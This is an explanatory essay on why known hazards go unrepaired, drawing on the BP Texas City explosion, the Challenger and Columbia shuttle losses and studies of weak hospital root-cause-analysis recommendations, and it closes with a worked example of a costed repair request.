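On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, which had a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 contractors in and around trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured 180 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the full account.

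A safer system would have caught the liquid in a large enough drum and burned the gas in a flare. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, investigators believed a flare system would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, passed up several chances to install one, and so did BP.

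| Year | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco planners propose eliminating stacks that vent to the air | Amoco gives the work no separate money in its ten-year capital plan, because it expects no regulation to require it |
| 1993 | A project would replace sewers throughout the refinery and substitute flares for the stacks | Amoco declines to pay the $400m cost |
| 1997 | Amoco replaces this unit's drum and stack | It installs similar equipment without a flare, despite its own safety standard |
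| 2002 | Engineers designing a flare line for another unit ask whether to make it big enough for this one too | The refinery manager chooses the smaller pipe, which saves $150,000 |
| 2002–03 | The "Clean Streams" project considers connecting the drum to a flare | The project's cost rises from $6m to $89m, and BP narrows it to meeting a benzene limit |

The $400m included new sewers for the whole refinery, and the $150,000 was only the saving from a smaller pipe, so neither figure is the cost of making this drum safe. Amoco's planning department also told the refineries to correct their own deficiencies but gave them no separate budget for the work.

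The Clean Streams engineers rejected the flare option partly because the unit had no up-to-date study of its relief valves. The refinery should have completed that study by 1993, but budget cuts had now postponed it until the end of 2004. A separate corrective action from 2003, a review of the same valves, was due on 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

The Texas City refinery's fixed costs fell by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999, and its capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. Texas City cut its own by about 23% in a single year, after inflation. Its managers cut shutdowns, inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills, among other things.

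BP's own staff and auditors recorded the effects. In 2002 the new director of BP's sites in the area ordered a study, which counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and recommended $235m of extra maintenance spending. A follow-up team traced the refinery's poor condition to a decade of maintenance cuts made without considering its specific needs. But that October, BP's vice-president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". A 2003 review of maintenance found that budget constraints had stopped most of the action items. The part of the refinery that later exploded scored below the acceptable minimum on 22 of 24 measures. In September 2003 auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent whatever money was on hand instead of asking for enough to deal with the risks.

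BP's spending on the refinery rose between 2000 and 2002, but mostly to deal with unplanned breakdowns and to pay for energy and environmental projects. In 2003 managers proposed a five-year, $150m programme for infrastructure, such as docks, tanks and utilities. It included $50m for piping but no specific request to address the problems that the 2002 study had found in the process units. Managers also greatly expanded a programme in which staff watched one another work, and recorded 48,000 observations in 2004. That same year they adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25%.

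Repenning and Sterman's model would predict much of this. The refinery spent the new money on breakdowns. Its managers also put much of the blame on workers. In a 2001 presentation they attributed 90% of injuries to unsafe acts, and the programme they expanded in 2004 did not typically examine equipment or management decisions.

### How far the cuts explain the explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure had weakened protection against major accidents at Texas City. BP disputed this. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that BP spokesman Neil Chapman pointed out that the company's own investigators had not named funding or budget decisions as root causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that when the board published preliminary findings in October 2006, another spokesman agreed that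 the accident had been preventable but said BP did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments.

On the board's recommendation, BP commissioned an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported significant problems with the prevention of major accidents at all five of BP's US refineries. It also thought the company relied too heavily on injury rates to judge its safety. But the panel's remit excluded the root causes of the explosion, so its report cannot settle the dispute over the budget cuts.

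BP has a point about some of the causes. The operators could have opened a valve, and managers could have put the trailers somewhere else, which costs far less than building a flare. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted after a 2018 explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, that the refinery had moved contractor trailers off its site in the early 2000s.

The evidence that money held back repairs is stronger. BP's own maintenance reviewers wrote that budget constraints had prevented most of the actions, and they wrote this before the explosion, when they had no accident to explain. The cuts also delayed the relief valve study that the flare option needed. Even with smaller cuts, BP might not have installed a flare. Amoco had turned the idea down in the early 1990s partly because it expected no regulation to require one, and it might have done so even with a larger budget. The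 U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) wanted regulators to require companies to assess how budget cuts would affect safety. Such an assessment, written in 1999, would have shown which risks BP knew it was taking.

Managers responded differently to pressure. One head of a BP refinery thought a further 25% cut, after those of the 1990s, was unsafe and refused to make it in full. At Lima, the remaining staff kept the maintenance programme going after BP announced the refinery's closure, and another company bought the refinery in 1998. Both refineries faced pressure from the same parent company as Texas City, so local managers and staff evidently had some choice.

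More money does not guarantee repairs either. Du Pont outspent its competitors but had worse uptime. In 2015, federal inspectors found that Washington Metro staff had missed maintenance and inspections because of limited access, too few people and poor coordination between departments. A former general manager recalled that two-thirds of those due at a safety training session would miss it because their managers needed them for something else. A larger repair budget would not have helped much while managers kept people away from the work.

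The Texas City explosion is not evidence of how often cuts like BP's lead to disaster. After an accident, investigators look for budget cuts or, at NASA, schedule pressure, and they usually find some because most organisations are under pressure. A fairer test would follow many refineries from before their budgets changed and compare the repairs each one deferred. Managers applying a sound cost test would mostly defer repairs that offered poor value, so if they also deferred some that would quickly pay for themselves, as the staff at Lima did with the butane, that would suggest pressure was crowding out repairs.

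Money is also a poor explanation for the response to earlier warnings at the same unit. The stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and the level in the tower had run high during most start-ups. Neither Amoco nor BP investigated any of this, although an investigation would have cost very little compared with a flare. The people running the unit had seen the tower run high so often that they may no longer have considered it an incident.

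## The case that organisations come to accept known faults

People at NASA grew used to a fault in the space shuttle, much as the operators at Texas City may have grown used to the high level in their tower. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA and calls the process the normalisation of deviance.

### How a warning becomes a baseline

In Vaughan's account, the process starts with a sign of danger, such as scorching on a part that should stay cool. Engineers take it seriously and measure the damage, look for a cause and test how much the part can stand. Reviewers then consider their evidence and formally accept the risk up to some limit. The next flight succeeds, which seems to confirm the analysis, so reviewers now regard that amount of scorching as normal. When slightly worse damage turns up, they have to explain only the difference.

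Each of these steps can be reasonable engineering. Vaughan did not expect to find that, because she had suspected misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a consultancy's page on her book, quotes her explaining that she treated rule violations as essential to misconduct, and so turned to the ones that the official investigators had identified. After long work in the archives, she concluded that people at NASA had mostly been following the rules. A waiver, for example, was a formal NASA procedure for setting aside a requirement, with its own paperwork and signatures.

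She therefore rejected the view that NASA's managers were "amoral calculators" who knew they were risking lives and went ahead because a delay would cost money. The threat of punishment might deter such managers, but those who sincerely believe that the shuttle is safe have no reason to change anything.

Successful flights are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem. If a flaw destroys one flight in 100 on average, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79%, and if it destroys one in 25, the chance is still 38%. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before Challenger's last launch, a record only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

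### The O-rings on Challenger

The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in steel segments, which workers stacked and joined. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and the designers expected hot gas never to touch either. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, describes how that expectation changed.

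In a 1977 pressure test, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, found that the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together. Its engineers did not expect serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, said leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. His branch chief signed two memos making much the same case, and the commission found no reply to either. The shuttle first flew in April 1981 with the same basic joint, though with larger O-rings and thicker shims to tighten it.

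Before each launch NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractor and went up through Marshall to headquarters. The main entries in the O-ring record follow.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the next readiness review or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system |
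| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a joint between segments and in a nozzle joint | Marshall recorded that no remedial action was necessary |
| 51-C, January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for six flights running |
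| 61-A, October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint, and gas past the primary rings of two segment joints | Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review for the next flight |

Two of the first nine flights came back with eroded or heated O-rings (one pair of boosters sank before anyone could look), and twelve of the next fifteen had some damage or heating at the seals. Engineers attributed this to the leak test done after assembly. Workers pumped air between the two rings in each joint, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded them. At ignition, hot gas shot through the holes in narrow jets. NASA and Thiokol knew that testing at higher pressure made more holes, but they raised the pressure anyway because a weak test could miss a ring that did not seal. The damage became more common, and they thought they understood it.

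Thiokol also calculated that a jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a laboratory test. NASA relied on that margin of about 5% to accept erosion on future flights. The nozzle-joint ring from 51-B then lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Engineers concluded that it had never sealed, blamed a leak test run at too low a pressure and proposed using a higher one. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar prediction for the joints between segments.

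The argument also relied on the backup ring. In December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint bent open, and it reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. Programme rules required a backup, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Managers at both Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases. Nearly two years after the waiver, a chart for headquarters still listed "redundancy" as a reason to accept the damage.

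Mulloy imposed the launch constraint of July 1985, then waived it six times in under six months. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in force until somebody had resolved the problem or given good reason to think that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he took the constraint to mean presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that the damage was still within NASA's experience.

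### A redesign without a deadline

By then NASA had started work on a repair. In April 1984 headquarters asked for a formal review of how the joints sealed, which Thiokol had to complete by 30 May. The company sent a plan in early May but did not deliver its final answer until August 1985, at a briefing for headquarters. The briefing recommended work "at an accelerated pace" to stop the erosion, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

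Three weeks earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his vice-president that the company could lose a flight unless it dedicated a team to the problem. Thiokol announced a task force the day after the briefing, and by the end of August it had 43 design ideas for the joints between segments and 20 for the nozzle joint. Then the work slowed. In October a Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" He wrote that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force, and that colleagues in manufacturing and quality had other significant work. By December the team had run one hot-gas test, which suggested that the test chamber needed a redesign. The engineers hoped to try a fix in a motor ground test then scheduled for January.

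The commission's history of the joint gives no budget for this work. The engineers complained about staff time, paperwork and a lack of management support, so it is unclear whether more money alone would have helped them work faster.

Brian Russell of Thiokol said that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed that December. Russell wrote a request to close the O-ring items. Asked why he had done so while the team was still looking for a fix, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986. Mulloy said that this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request. Challenger launched on 28 January with its joints at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

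### Structural secrecy

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Departments specialise, reports get shorter as they move up, and busy managers rely on summaries.

In the readiness review after 51-C, for example, Thiokol's analysis of the damage ran to 18 pages and noted that cold had made gas more likely to get past the rings. The one-page version for headquarters left out temperature. NASA's chief engineer later told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no reliable backup. The chief astronaut called it "the secret seal". The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite anyone from NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when Thiokol's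 engineers warned Marshall about the cold.

A redesign of this size needed support from senior officials, who were mostly told the verdict, "acceptable", but not the doubts behind it. They had less excuse after a briefing in August 1985. The commission judged the history in that briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before another flight, but NASA flew five more missions before Challenger's final one.

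The same record weakens Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules. The claim fits the reviews of 1984 and early 1985 well, but not the handling of the launch constraint. NASA required Marshall to report such constraints to the shuttle programme's managers at the next level up, who apparently never learned of this one. The commission found neither the constraint nor its waivers in any readiness briefing.

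### Foam on Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joint after the accident and resumed flights in September 1988. The shuttle had a second familiar fault. Foam insulation, meant to stop ice forming on the large external fuel tank, kept breaking off and hitting the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the history of this fault.

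The design rules said that the tank must shed no debris, because parts of the orbiter's heat shield were soft enough to mark with light thumbnail pressure. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Over the shuttle's life, orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Engineers changed the tank's foam many times in 25 years without solving the problem. In 1986 a senior shuttle manager described the foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

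Some of the biggest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where struts joined the tank to the orbiter. Investigators found seven losses from it in the 72 flights with photographs good enough to check, or about one in ten.

After the first foam loss, in 1983, NASA logged an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that a named part of the agency had to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and no record shows that anyone corrected the cause. After the second, in 1990, engineers poked small vent holes in nearby foam because they thought trapped gas was forcing foam off. Experiments after the accident suggested that other mechanisms might cause the loss.

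In June 1992 a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off the space shuttle, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. Two NASA offices each logged an anomaly. One closed its anomaly two days before the next flight, calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the other decided that foam loss was not a safety issue at all. Nobody noticed the next two foam losses, in October 1992 and 1994, until investigators reviewed the film in 2003.

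NASA's definition of an accepted risk required the threat to be known and understood, impossible to eliminate completely and unlikely to recur. Foam came off on most flights, and Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* reports that NASA did not fully understand why. Foam loss therefore met at most one of the three conditions.

### The action after STS-112

On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis, on flight STS-112, lost a 4-by-5-by-12-inch corner of the left ramp. The piece hit the ring attaching a booster to the tank and left a hole about 3 inches deep. NASA's photographic analysts recommended logging an in-flight anomaly, as the agency had done for every earlier ramp loss it knew about. The programme's control board, under the shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, decided against it.

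The control board instead assigned the office responsible for the tank an "action" to find the root cause of the foam loss and propose a corrective action. It was due on 5 December 2002, after the next shuttle, STS-113, was scheduled to launch on 10 November. The tank office would have had to deal with an anomaly before that launch, but it could finish an action afterwards. At the readiness review for STS-113, managers formally accepted that it was safe to fly with foam losses. The due date then slipped until after the planned return of the following flight, STS-107, so NASA had chosen to fly two missions before learning why the ramp had broken.

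Columbia launched on its last flight, STS-107, on 16 January 2003, and 81.7 seconds later foam from the left ramp hit the leading edge of the left wing and broke through the heat shield, according to Spaceflight Now. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

The space station influenced the decision to keep flying the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found intense pressure to deliver a station module called Node 2 by a date the Board considered artificial. The station's needs had become the main influence on the shuttle's launch schedule, and any launch delay held up the station's assembly. The shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had repeatedly taken money from it to cover the station's cost overruns. NASA had also cut the shuttle workforce, and uncertainty about how long the shuttle would keep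 flying had delayed safety upgrades.

A programme in that position might well have struggled to pay for a new ramp. After STS-112, however, there was not yet a repair to price, because the tank office still had to give the control board a cause and a proposal.

### Why an accepted fault gets no money

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes one of the booster managers, who said that because NASA had accepted and expected erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

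While an anomaly is open, somebody has to investigate it, design a fix and ask for the money before the next launch. Once reviewers accept the fault, most of that work stops, and they only note it in the next review. The same could happen to the corroded relief line at the invented plant. If the manager renews the risk acceptance every year because the line has held so far, the engineer may eventually stop sending in the request for $600,000. The replacement would then go unfunded without head office ever comparing it with other uses of the money.

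Acceptance differs from production pressure mainly in that people under production pressure still want the repair. Foam loss fits Vaughan's account for most of its history. The O-rings fit it until the middle of 1985, when the damage on 51-B frightened engineers at both Thiokol and Marshall. After that the engineers wanted the joint fixed, and their complaints about busy colleagues fit Repenning and Sterman's account. Acceptance still did harm, because managers who considered the old joint safe to fly could let the new one wait.

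Giving every risk acceptance an expiry date is meant to make somebody repeat the analysis, but this precaution has limits. Each of Mulloy's waivers lasted for one flight, and he simply issued another. He was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, and this conflict helps to explain why the Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority to rule on waivers.

### Thirty-three studies

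Vaughan's idea has spread far beyond NASA, and the 2023 review tried to establish what researchers had learned from it. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers on the normalisation of deviance or risk, and kept 33. The exclusions included papers outside high-risk industries, papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents and 20 whose full text they could not get. One researcher coded the relevant passages, and the team grouped the codes into seven themes. Fourteen of the 33 papers were about health care, and most of the rest covered oil and gas, other process industries and transport.

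The resulting framework describes a loop in which production pressure, poor procedures, leadership and culture encourage people to depart from a standard. When nothing bad happens, they become less sensitive to the risk and do it again, unless somebody responds to the early warnings. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health-care papers. Reduced sensitivity to risk came up in only 3 of them, compared with 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries. The health-care papers therefore rarely discussed the part of the theory that most clearly distinguishes it from production pressure.

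The underlying evidence is thin, as Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge. By their count, 21 of the papers used secondary data and another seven were case studies, which leaves five or six. They did not grade the papers for quality, because most were conceptual, and they call their framework preliminary and untested. Counting how many authors mention a theme shows what safety researchers believe, but not whether the theme causes accidents or how often organisations accept faults they ought to repair.

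The review describes one study with more informative data. Dillon and colleagues (2013) counted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after the two accidents, and found that reports declined as successful flights accumulated. They think people had stopped reporting familiar problems, but reports would also fall if engineers were fixing faults and the shuttle was getting safer. The foam and O-ring histories suggest that at least some of the decline was not due to improvement, but they do not show how much.

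### Hindsight and the choice of cases

After an accident, the warnings about the part that failed stand out from everything else that worried engineers at the time. The official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Rogers Commission that people had considered the booster one of the least worrisome parts of the shuttle. Anyone who now reads only the O-ring memos, in order, will find the danger much more obvious than he did.

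Hindsight does not explain everything, because some people saw the danger beforehand. Ray asked for a redesign before the shuttle had flown, and Boisjoly predicted the loss of a flight six months before it happened. The temperature data were also available. According to the commission's figures, segment joints suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If cold had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. On the eve of the launch, managers looked at temperatures only for the flights with damage, which concealed the pattern. Choosing a temperature cut-off is easier after an accident, but managers would not have needed hindsight to include the undamaged flights.

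The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, but organisations also accept many faults that never hurt anybody. Some of those acceptances are correct, as the economists' cost test would predict. To learn whether formal acceptance is dangerous in general, somebody would need to trace what happened after every waiver NASA signed in, say, 1983. Vaughan's defenders can reply that she was explaining how sensible people reach a bad decision, which one well-documented case can show. That is fair, but it doesn't help a manager with 50 accepted faults find the dangerous one.

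Looser use of the term has made the evidence harder to interpret. Several papers in the 2023 review concern staff who knowingly take shortcuts, such as clinicians who disconnect a patient's monitors early to free the operating room. Safety+Health's *The role of ‘normalization of deviance’ in workplace injuries*, an interview with contributors to the review, describes norms drifting away from standard operating procedures. Xu et al. (2024), in *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach*, apply the idea to any departure from proper decisions, behaviours or conditions that gradually becomes the norm. In Vaughan's case, the reviews themselves approved the departure, which is nearly the opposite of a shortcut. A hospital can deal with shortcuts through supervision or better-designed procedures, but neither would have produced a new booster joint, because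 the supervisors themselves needed to change their minds.

### Did the managers know?

Other readers of the same record think NASA's managers did weigh cost and schedule against safety. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Rogers Commission as concluding that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Managers who knew were close to being amoral calculators, but "should have known" could also describe the people in Vaughan's account.

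Cost and schedule do appear in the record. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly because its bid was the cheapest, although it ranked last of four on design. Two officials told the Rogers Commission that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. The commission found that the growing number of flights had concentrated resources on near-term problems.

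Vaughan did not deny any of this, but argued that NASA's engineers and managers had come to see meeting the schedule as part of doing the job properly, so they did not experience it as gambling with lives. This is hard to test, since a manager may sign the same form whether or not they realise they are gambling. Mulloy's conduct is evidence both for and against her view. A week after 51-C he sent an urgent message demanding a full account of every O-ring incident, which would be odd in someone trying to hide the problem. But his constraint never reached the managers above him, and his explanations came after seven people had died.

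The history of foam damage distinguishes the two explanations slightly better. NASA called the damage an accepted risk in 1992, years before any station module had flown, so the Node 2 deadline cannot have been the original reason for accepting it. In 2002, with the deadline approaching, the control board stopped requiring even an answer about the foam before the next launch. Managers had probably come to believe the foam was harmless because they had seen it so often, and the schedule then gave them a reason not to check.

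## The case that recommendations are too weak or too many to fund

Many patient-safety researchers and some accident investigators blame the recommendations themselves for much of the failure to repair known hazards. After an investigation, hospital managers often have no repair to price because the investigators have asked only for training or a reminder. NASA's control board also had no repair to price when it discussed the foam loss of October 2002.

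*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a case at a large American teaching hospital where a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The reviewers decided that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and attributed the event partly to human error. They proposed re-emphasising the policy at two staff meetings. Nobody asked for a better way of counting sponges, so the hospital had no such request to fund or refuse.

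### The action hierarchy

US hospitals usually investigate their worst incidents by root cause analysis, in which a small team works back from the event to the conditions that allowed it. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) tries to shift attention to the actions that follow the analysis. Its main tool, the action hierarchy, came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and sorts proposed actions into three grades of strength. Stronger actions depend less on people remembering to do the right thing.

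Suppose a nurse draws up an oral liquid medicine and injects it into a drip line by mistake. The syringe fits the line, so nothing stops her. The hospital could respond in several ways.

| Strength | Action | How the error could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Supply syringes for oral medicines whose tips do not fit a drip line | Somebody fetches an ordinary syringe from another ward |
| Intermediate | Add a bedside checklist that includes the route for each medicine | A busy nurse skips the checklist |
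| Weak | Retrain the nurses and remind them to check the route | A nurse forgets, or joins the ward after the training |

Engineers call the strong action a forcing function because the equipment physically prevents the mistake. The *Action Hierarchy Tool* from the Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) gives a similar example of drip connectors that cannot join another device's tubing. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) accepts weak actions as stopgaps but asks teams to find at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause.

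### What hospitals ask for

Kellogg and colleagues read 302 incident reviews that a teaching hospital completed between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the reviewers proposed nothing. The other 106 contained 499 proposals, according to the paper's results (the abstract gives 731, but the reported average of 4.7 per review fits 499). Training made up 20% of the proposals, process changes 19.6% and reinforcement of existing policies 15.2%.

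Surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital reviewed every case. Kellogg and colleagues blame the quality of the proposals. They may be right, but the hospital performed 35,000 operations a year, so a few such cases would be likely even with good precautions. The study also did not track whether staff carried out the proposals.

Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, used the action hierarchy to grade every recommendation from reviews of the most serious incidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. The 227 reviews contained 1,137 recommendations, of which 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the reviews, the investigators made no strong recommendations.

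*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, the review of hospital investigations mentioned earlier, pooled ten studies with 4,579 recommendations. It classed 223 as strong, which is 5% of the total, or 7% of those that fitted the hierarchy. Training accounted for 1,257, and another 656 were too vague to grade. Only 16 were for a forcing function like the oral syringe.

The pooled figures include both earlier studies, so they do not independently confirm them. A single Brazilian hospital also supplied 29% of the recommendations, including 280 that amounted to "provide counseling". The grading is also rough, since the reviewers counted improving an existing policy as medium but writing a new one as weak. Of the 223 strong recommendations, 44 were for "tangible involvement by leadership", which may not change any equipment. But regrading a few hundred recommendations would not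 alter the main result that hospital investigators seldom ask for a change of design.

It is less certain that strong actions work better. Hospitals mostly took these hierarchies from other industries, and *Exploring the "Black Box"* found little evidence testing them in health care. In one of the pooled studies, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84% had made things better or much better. This is weak evidence for the actions because the managers were rating their own hospitals' work, but the evidence against them is not much better. The reasoning behind the hierarchy is still sound in many cases. For example, a syringe that does not fit will stop a tired nurse from making a mistake that training may not prevent.

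### Why the weak action wins

A review team at Kellogg's hospital typically had six to eight members, who met once or twice and had to finish within 30 to 60 days of the incident. A team can arrange a training session in that time, and the ward can close the action with an attendance sheet. New syringes need a supplier, a trial, a purchasing decision and a plan for removing the old stock. Building work or expensive equipment also needs capital approval, which may take longer than the investigation.

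Investigators may also recommend only what they think their hospital can change. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, warns that changes to the system are often harder to engineer than training.

Training looks cheaper than it is. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 nurses an extra hour of training every year, and an hour of a nurse's time costs $50. The training costs $50,000 a year. If the special syringes would add $30,000 a year to the hospital's purchasing bill, they are the better buy. But a purchasing manager has to approve the $30,000, while nobody has to request the $50,000 because it is part of the wages the wards already pay.

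The closed training action then makes the syringes harder to obtain, because a manager who looks up the incident will see it recorded as dealt with. Weak recommendations can therefore leave the remedy for a hazard unfunded even in a hospital that carries out every recommendation. A survey cited in *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* found that most Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety saw serious incidents recur and thought weak recommendations might be part of the reason.

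### Too many to read

Weak recommendations are also quick to write, so they accumulate. Lea reports concern that they add to "safety clutter", safety work that takes up staff time without making anyone safer.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examined the problem with a group of other national health organisations that began meeting in March 2023. HSSIB's 2024 report *Recommendations but no action* reports that hospitals and other providers felt "swamped" by recommendations. Some had received hundreds and did not know where to start. A 2019 paper counted 126 organisations with some regulatory influence over providers, as well as 211 local commissioning groups. NHS England's register for maternity and newborn care alone lists 708 recommendations.

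If a manager spent two hours on each of those 708, checking whether it applied and estimating its cost, the job would take about nine months of full-time work. Some won't apply to a given hospital, but the manager has to check them all to find out which do.

Several faults make this sorting harder:

- Some recommendations duplicate or contradict others, partly because national bodies investigate related subjects without knowing of each other's work.
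- Most have no costs attached, so managers cannot compare them. Those that fit an existing funding stream, or have political support, tend to go first.
- Some ask people to do things outside their power. NHS England's guidance for writing recommendations suggests that if one needs new money, its authors should address it to a body that provides funding, not to the hospital that would do the work.
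- Hospitals hesitate to reject even irrelevant recommendations, because they fear looking defensive or indifferent to safety.

The last of these helps to explain why so many recommendations are neither rejected nor funded, because a hospital that cannot safely reject a recommendation has good reason to accept it and then not act on it.

HSSIB and its partners proposed more work on four things: guidance on creating and carrying out recommendations, a searchable store of existing recommendations, a second store showing investigations under way, and a monitoring system. A board drawn from several agencies would use the monitoring system to report to the health department when nobody had acted on a recommendation. The report gives no cost or completion date for any of these. HSSIB also acknowledges that it does not carry out cost-benefit analysis for its own recommendations.

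The evidence comes from workshops and discussions, and the group did not count how many recommendations were uncosted, duplicated or sent to the wrong people. The figure of 126 is the number of bodies with influence over hospitals, not the number that issue recommendations. The complaints are still believable because they come partly from the organisations responsible for the recommendations.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch told the group that it had a similar habit in the 1980s and 1990s, when it produced hundreds of recommendations, many of which specified exactly what to do. It now describes the risk and the outcome it wants, and leaves the recipient to design the solution. It doesn't repeat a rejected recommendation without new evidence.

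Leaving the solution open makes sense when the recipient knows the equipment better than the investigator does. But, as HSSIB points out, the investigator then cannot price the solution. The recipient's engineers therefore have to turn the recommendation into a costed request before any finance committee sees it.

### Rewriting a vague recommendation

The invented plant with the corroded relief line could not price a recommendation to "consider improving the condition of relief piping". By October its engineers have finished the design, and the plant manager could send head office this instead:

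> I request $600,000 of capital to replace forty metres of relief line with corrosion-resistant alloy, on a new route that drains. I will own the work and complete it by 30 April, during the planned shutdown. To meet that date, I need the committee's approval by 15 November and the planners' agreement to reopen the shutdown's work list. Our engineers estimate a 1 in 500 chance each year that the present line will burst and cause an accident that kills two people and costs us $40m. The new line would cut that to 1 in 5,000. If we wait five years for the next shutdown, we accept about a 1 in 100 chance of the accident in the meantime. An inspector will confirm by 30 April that the line is in place and holds no water. After a year, readings should show that it has lost less than 0.1 mm of thickness. If the committee refuses, I ask its chair to record the reason and sign the risk acceptance.

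The committee can check whether the new line is worth funding. The line would prevent an expected 0.036 accidents over 20 years, which is worth $1.44m in avoided damage before counting the 0.07 deaths averted or discounting later years. If the accident is ten times less likely than the engineers think, the avoided damage falls to $144,000. The committee might reasonably refuse in that case, but it would know to question the estimate of the accident's likelihood.

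The owner is the plant manager because the maintenance engineer cannot approve this much money or reopen the work list. Under the *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, the April inspection would count as a process measure and the thickness readings as an outcome measure.

Writing such a request takes weeks of engineers' time, so a plant could not do it for hundreds of recommendations. Investigators who want a request written for their most important repair have to make fewer recommendations.

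### Fitting the repair to the budget

Once investigators learn what a finance committee will approve, they may stop recommending anything else. At the invented plant, they could recommend a $15,000 patch, which the engineer can approve by herself. The line would still fill with rainwater, even though the recommendation was clear, costed and closed on time.

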